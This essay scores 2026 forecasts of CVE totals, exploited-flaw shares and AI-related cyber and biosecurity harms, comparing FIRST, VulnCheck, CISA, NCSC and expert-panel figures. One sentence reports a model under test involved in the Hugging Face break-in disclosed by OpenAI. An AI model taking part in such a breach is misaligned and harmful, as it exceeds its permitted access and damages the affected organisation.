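In June, FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). The actual total passed that figure in September (DefectDojo, 2026, *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September*). The revision used data through April, when about 5,100 CVEs were appearing each month. The monthly average rose to about 9,400 from May to August and about 16,000 from September to mid-November. The new data improved the forecast only slightly because the largest increase came after April.

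KnowBe4's *100,000+ New Vulnerabilities This Year and Most Will Be Zero-Days Exploited Faster*, which was online by early May, got the year's total about right. It predicted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities, partly because it expected AI to help people write far more software, and so more bugs. KnowBe4 sells security training, and many vendors predict record numbers, so one success is weak evidence of skill. The article also predicted that most of the flaws would be "zero days". If that means flaws that attackers use before a fix exists, the prediction was far too high, since only about 1.4% of flaws are known to have been exploited at all.

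### Why the drift looked so large in May

FIRST's June revision came with a figure showing CVEs running 46.3% above the forecast. Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of the forecast, had calculated it from data through April in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026). He needed monthly figures to compare four months of data with an annual forecast, so he used a February series that adds up to 43,757 and called that total FIRST's annual forecast. But the total is 26% below the median FIRST announced, and it would have meant fewer CVEs than in 2025.

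The two numbers probably come from different models. Gamblin describes a model trained on the behavior of 2024 and 2025, while FIRST describes one that allows for a change in publishing patterns in 2017 and 2018. The choice of baseline determines almost the whole result:

| Baseline | Expected, January to April | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly series totaling 43,757 | 13,873 | 20,293 | +46% |
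| FIRST's median, spread evenly over the year | 19,809 | 20,293 | +2% |

Spreading the forecast evenly over the year is crude, because a count that grows through the year should start below its average. Still, the forecast FIRST had announced was close to correct in April and failed later for other reasons.

Gamblin attributed most of the early excess to two organizations that assign CVE numbers. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, published 4,313 CVEs in the first four months, up from 785 a year earlier. It was assigning CVE numbers to older warnings that it had previously listed only under its own identifiers. VulnCheck, which assigns numbers to flaws that nobody else has claimed, published 837, up from 26. Their combined increase of 4,339 equals about two-thirds of the excess of 6,420. Some of their entries were for new flaws, so their cataloging of old ones explains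 at most that share.

He concluded that 2026 was not seeing a "vulnerability explosion" and warned that the total could fall short of his revised forecast of 65,632 if GitHub finished its backlog. However, *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), from the same month, found that CVEs had risen by 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache. These organizations make the affected software themselves, so a catalog catching up on other people's old warnings is a poor explanation for the increases.

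By November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck was attributing most of the increase to AI-assisted searching. The timing fits, because the surge began after Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. The direct evidence is weaker, because VulnCheck could attribute only 1,061 flaws in the first half of the year, about 3% of the total, to AI-assisted discovery, though many finders probably don't mention their tools.

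Some CVE entries may not be security flaws. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) points out that the team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, assigns CVE numbers on the principle that "any bug could be a security bug". That policy made the team the third-largest publisher of CVEs in 2025. Anyone forecasting CVE totals therefore has to predict what a few large publishers will decide to count, as well as how many flaws people and AI systems will find.

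### Whether more flaws mean more danger

In June, FIRST described the number of flaws that need action as flat. In November, VulnCheck said attackers were exploiting a steady share of recorded flaws, about 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The two statements use different definitions. They appear to conflict because the number of recorded flaws had doubled, so a steady share would mean twice as many exploited flaws.

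In his May analysis, Gamblin called a flaw "actionable" if it was on the list of known exploited flaws kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or scored above 10% in EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. For the rest of the year, he forecast 69 actionable flaws among 10,800 numbered by GitHub and VulnCheck. That supports the claim that extra cataloging adds little danger, but the forecast doesn't cover flaws numbered by Microsoft, Google or anyone else.

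VulnCheck's 1.4% is a ratio of two counts that cover different flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) divides the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in a period, whatever year they date from, by the number of CVEs published in that period. For 2025, VulnCheck (2026) reported 884 newly listed flaws, of which 422 (47.7%) had 2025 CVE numbers. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* used the 422 for its 1%. VulnCheck thus produced two exploited shares for 2025, one about twice the other.

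| What counts as exploited | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, all flaws newly listed during the year | 884 (1.8% of CVEs published) | 1,363 by mid-November (1.4%) |
| VulnCheck, only flaws published that year | 422 (0.9%) | No comparable figure |
| CISA, all flaws newly listed during the year | 245 (0.5%) | 283 by early November (0.3%) |

The CISA counts come from NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) gives about 200 for 2026, apparently because it counts only flaws that were also numbered that year.

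On VulnCheck's definition, the number of exploited flaws had risen by 54% with almost seven weeks left. It had not doubled, because the share of published flaws that were exploited fell from 1.8% to 1.4%. That share is steady only compared with the first half of 2026, and in the second half of 2023 it was 2.7%. A falling share doesn't prove that software is getting safer, because the CVE program has allowed more organizations to issue CVE numbers, which increases the published flaws without adding to the exploited ones. For that reason, Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks both counts, never divides one by the other.

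The best support for "flat" comes from a count with a fixed time window. Garrity found that about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. Without a fixed window, recent flaws would look safer than they are, because attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication.

FIRST's description was reasonable in June but looks doubtful now. VulnCheck listed 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and, if its counting rules stayed the same, 868 more by mid-November, a daily pace 2.3 times as high. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogs including VulnCheck's, had only 674 at the end of August, so most of the increase probably came in the following ten weeks. Attackers may have become that much more active, but such a sudden jump could also come from a change in how VulnCheck finds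 or records exploitation.

Neither list is complete. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real flaws. In the first half of the year, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. Even before the 2026 surge, organizations faced significantly more flaws from CISA's shorter list than a year earlier, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026).

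These differences greatly affect a budget. Suppose the invented company spends ten minutes assessing every new CVE. FIRST's median would have implied about 9,900 hours in 2026, or six people's work. A total of 100,000 CVEs would take 16,700 hours, or ten people's work. Assessing only VulnCheck's 1,363 exploited flaws would take 227 hours, and the company would not need a forecast of the total.

But a company that waits for a flaw to appear on such a list will sometimes be too late. Attackers were already using 23% of the flaws VulnCheck listed in the first half of 2026 by the day each flaw's CVE appeared. A CISA directive from June combines recorded attacks with precaution by requiring US federal agencies to ask whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control the attacker would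 gain. Only the second question depends on past attacks. In the worst case, the agency has three days to fix the flaw.

Fixing everything quickly has its own risks. IBTimes Australia reported that Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, partly blamed recent outages at large companies on the "unintended consequences of patching".

### Official and analyst predictions

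The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a published scale that links its probability words to numbers, with "almost certain" meaning about 95% or more. In January 2024, NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. NCSC assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI during that time, according to Industrial Cyber's *UK NCSC report warns of increased ransomware threat with rise of AI*.

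The deadline passed in January 2026, and the prediction was probably right about the direction. NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated, cyber chief to warn* later described criminals as already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but this is the forecaster's own judgment, not an independent count. A proper test would compare the number of attacks with the number that would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. The forecast also didn't specify how large the increase would be, so a 1% increase would have counted as much as a 500% increase. If the prediction counts as correct, a forecast of 95% earns a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 90% earns 0.01. Such a safe prediction is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill.

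In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* made the more specific judgment that it was "highly likely" (about 80% to 90% on the NCSC's scale) that the spread of AI tools would give more state and non-state attackers access to AI-enabled intrusion. The period is not over, but Anthropic found that every class of attacker it investigated was using a largely autonomous method by September 2026, which suggests that the judgment was correct. The assessment also says that poor security will almost certainly increase the "opportunity" for attackers to misuse AI. That judgment can't be scored, because unused opportunities leave no record.

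Forrester predicted that in 2026 a company's AI agents would cause a public breach and that people would be dismissed over it. The first half arguably came true in July, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, though that involved a model under test rather than an agent that a company had put to work. Forrester held its own mid-year check on July 17, four days before the disclosure. The prediction as a whole cannot be scored, because Forrester gave no probability and the year is not over.

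Before the 2024 elections, many people warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake video or audio made with AI. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, partly because of AI. In December, Meta reported that AI-made content on elections, politics and social topics had been less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections. The strongest warnings therefore look exaggerated. But they can't be scored, because most were claims that deepfakes "could" mislead voters, with no number of voters or fakes that would determine whether they were right. Meta's figure also leaves out fakes that no fact-checker noticed, and some of the warnings may have prompted the precautions that made them look exaggerated.

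The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site that has since closed, posted a much better question about harm. *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts between December 2025 and the deadline. The question stayed open until its last day, which suggests that the answer was no, since a qualifying attack would normally have settled it sooner.

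Even this wording is ambiguous. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for sabotaging the refrigerators of about 700 French supermarkets. Anyone applying RAND's question to such an attack would have to decide whether supermarkets are critical infrastructure, how much disruption is significant, and whether the attackers' use of AI made it "AI-enabled".

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September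 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow.

The Brier score for 60% is 0.16, which looks respectable because the experts were on the right side of 50%. However, the event came surprisingly early. A 60% chance over 15 years is about 6% a year if the yearly chance is constant, and the event happened in the first year. The experts didn't give yearly figures, but few people who expected a solution within months would have answered 60% for 2040. A forecast of 60% by 2027 would have been much better but would get the same score on this question, so a question with a distant deadline is an imprecise test of how well forecasters predict the speed of progress.

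The experts also disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between individuals, and the other half from each individual's own uncertainty. Some members of the panel may have expected the result much sooner than the median suggests. A company that relies on such a panel should therefore look at the spread of forecasts as well as the median.

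In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) described the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round in 2025. Repeating a question can reveal a problem with the forecasts before any deadline arrives. A good forecaster's revisions should be about as likely to go up as down, because a forecaster who expects to revise in one direction should do so now. If a panel moves its dates earlier every year, its previous dates were probably too late.

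Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* separates forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of harm. Experts estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, both overall and if AI enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. Most expected AI to match a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. Testing showed that a model had already done so in April 2025, so their capability forecasts were at least five years too late.

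The epidemic forecasts cannot be scored until 2029, and even then only one of the assumed scenarios will have happened. A year without such an epidemic would barely distinguish a forecast of 1% from one of 3%. The experts' mistake about the virology test does not show that they underestimated the danger, because a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still not enable a novice to do it.

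The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's newest round on risk, which covers financial losses from cybercrime, a smaller-scale AI harm event, and a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. None of these forecasts can be scored yet. Forecasts of cybercrime losses will be the most useful to check, because losses vary from year to year and forecasters will get regular feedback.

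### Did capability forecasts run low and harm forecasts run high?

Most of the forecasts predict either what AI and its users can do or what damage will follow. Forecasts of CVE totals fit the first group imperfectly, because the totals also depend on how vulnerabilities are cataloged.

| Forecast | Predicts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST and Coalition, CVEs in 2024 | Flaws found | Too low |
| FIRST, CVEs in 2025 | Flaws found | Median too low, range correct |
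| FIRST, CVEs in 2026 | Flaws found | Median too low, interval undecided |
| KnowBe4, CVEs in 2026 | Flaws found | About right |
| Murphy and colleagues, Millennium Prize Problem | Capability | Too slow |
| Forecasting Research Institute, virology test | Capability | Too slow |
| NCSC, wider access to AI-enabled intrusion by 2027 | Capability | Probably right, not yet due |
| NCSC, more and worse attacks by 2026 | Harm | Probably right, size cannot be scored |
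| FIRST, number of flaws needing action | Harm | Possibly too low, definitions differ |
| Forrester, breach and dismissals | Harm | Cannot be scored as a whole |
| Deepfakes in the 2024 elections | Harm | Looks too high, cannot be scored |

The first half of the suspected pattern has some support. Every numerical forecast in the upper part of the table, except KnowBe4's, was too low or too slow. But these errors are far from independent. FIRST and Coalition missed the same increase in 2024, and FIRST uses similar data every year. Progress in the same family of AI models caused the mathematics result, the virology result and much of the rise in CVEs. If this leaves about three independent cases, all three would err in this direction one time in eight even if forecasters had no bias.

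Timing also makes capability forecasts look worse than they are. Suppose experts give 100 different breakthroughs a 60% chance each by 2040, and those probabilities are correct. At a constant yearly chance, about six breakthroughs happen in the first year. Anyone who reviews the resolved questions after that year will find six forecasts that seem too slow and none that seem too fast, because no forecast can prove too fast until 2040. The mathematics result is an example of this. The virology forecast is better evidence that experts expected progress to be too slow, since the model had already reached the level they thought was years away.

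The second half of the pattern has almost no support. The only warning that looks clearly too high is the one about deepfakes, and it has no agreed threshold. The claim that the number of dangerous flaws was flat may even have been too low. In the summer, Garrity called AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available", because attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws credited to AI. VulnCheck's counts are the most detailed available, but it sells help with choosing which flaws to fix, so it has a commercial interest in the view that most flaws don't matter. Attackers had used 1.3% of the flaws credited to AI, about the same share as for other flaws. If that share holds while AI finds many more flaws, attackers will have more to use.

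A better test will have to wait until more forecasts of harm reach their end dates. Forrester's forecast period ends on December 31, the NCSC's second assessment runs to 2027, and the epidemic forecasts concern 2028. The MIT-led study's estimates of catastrophe run to late 2030, but its broad categories will leave room to dispute the outcomes.
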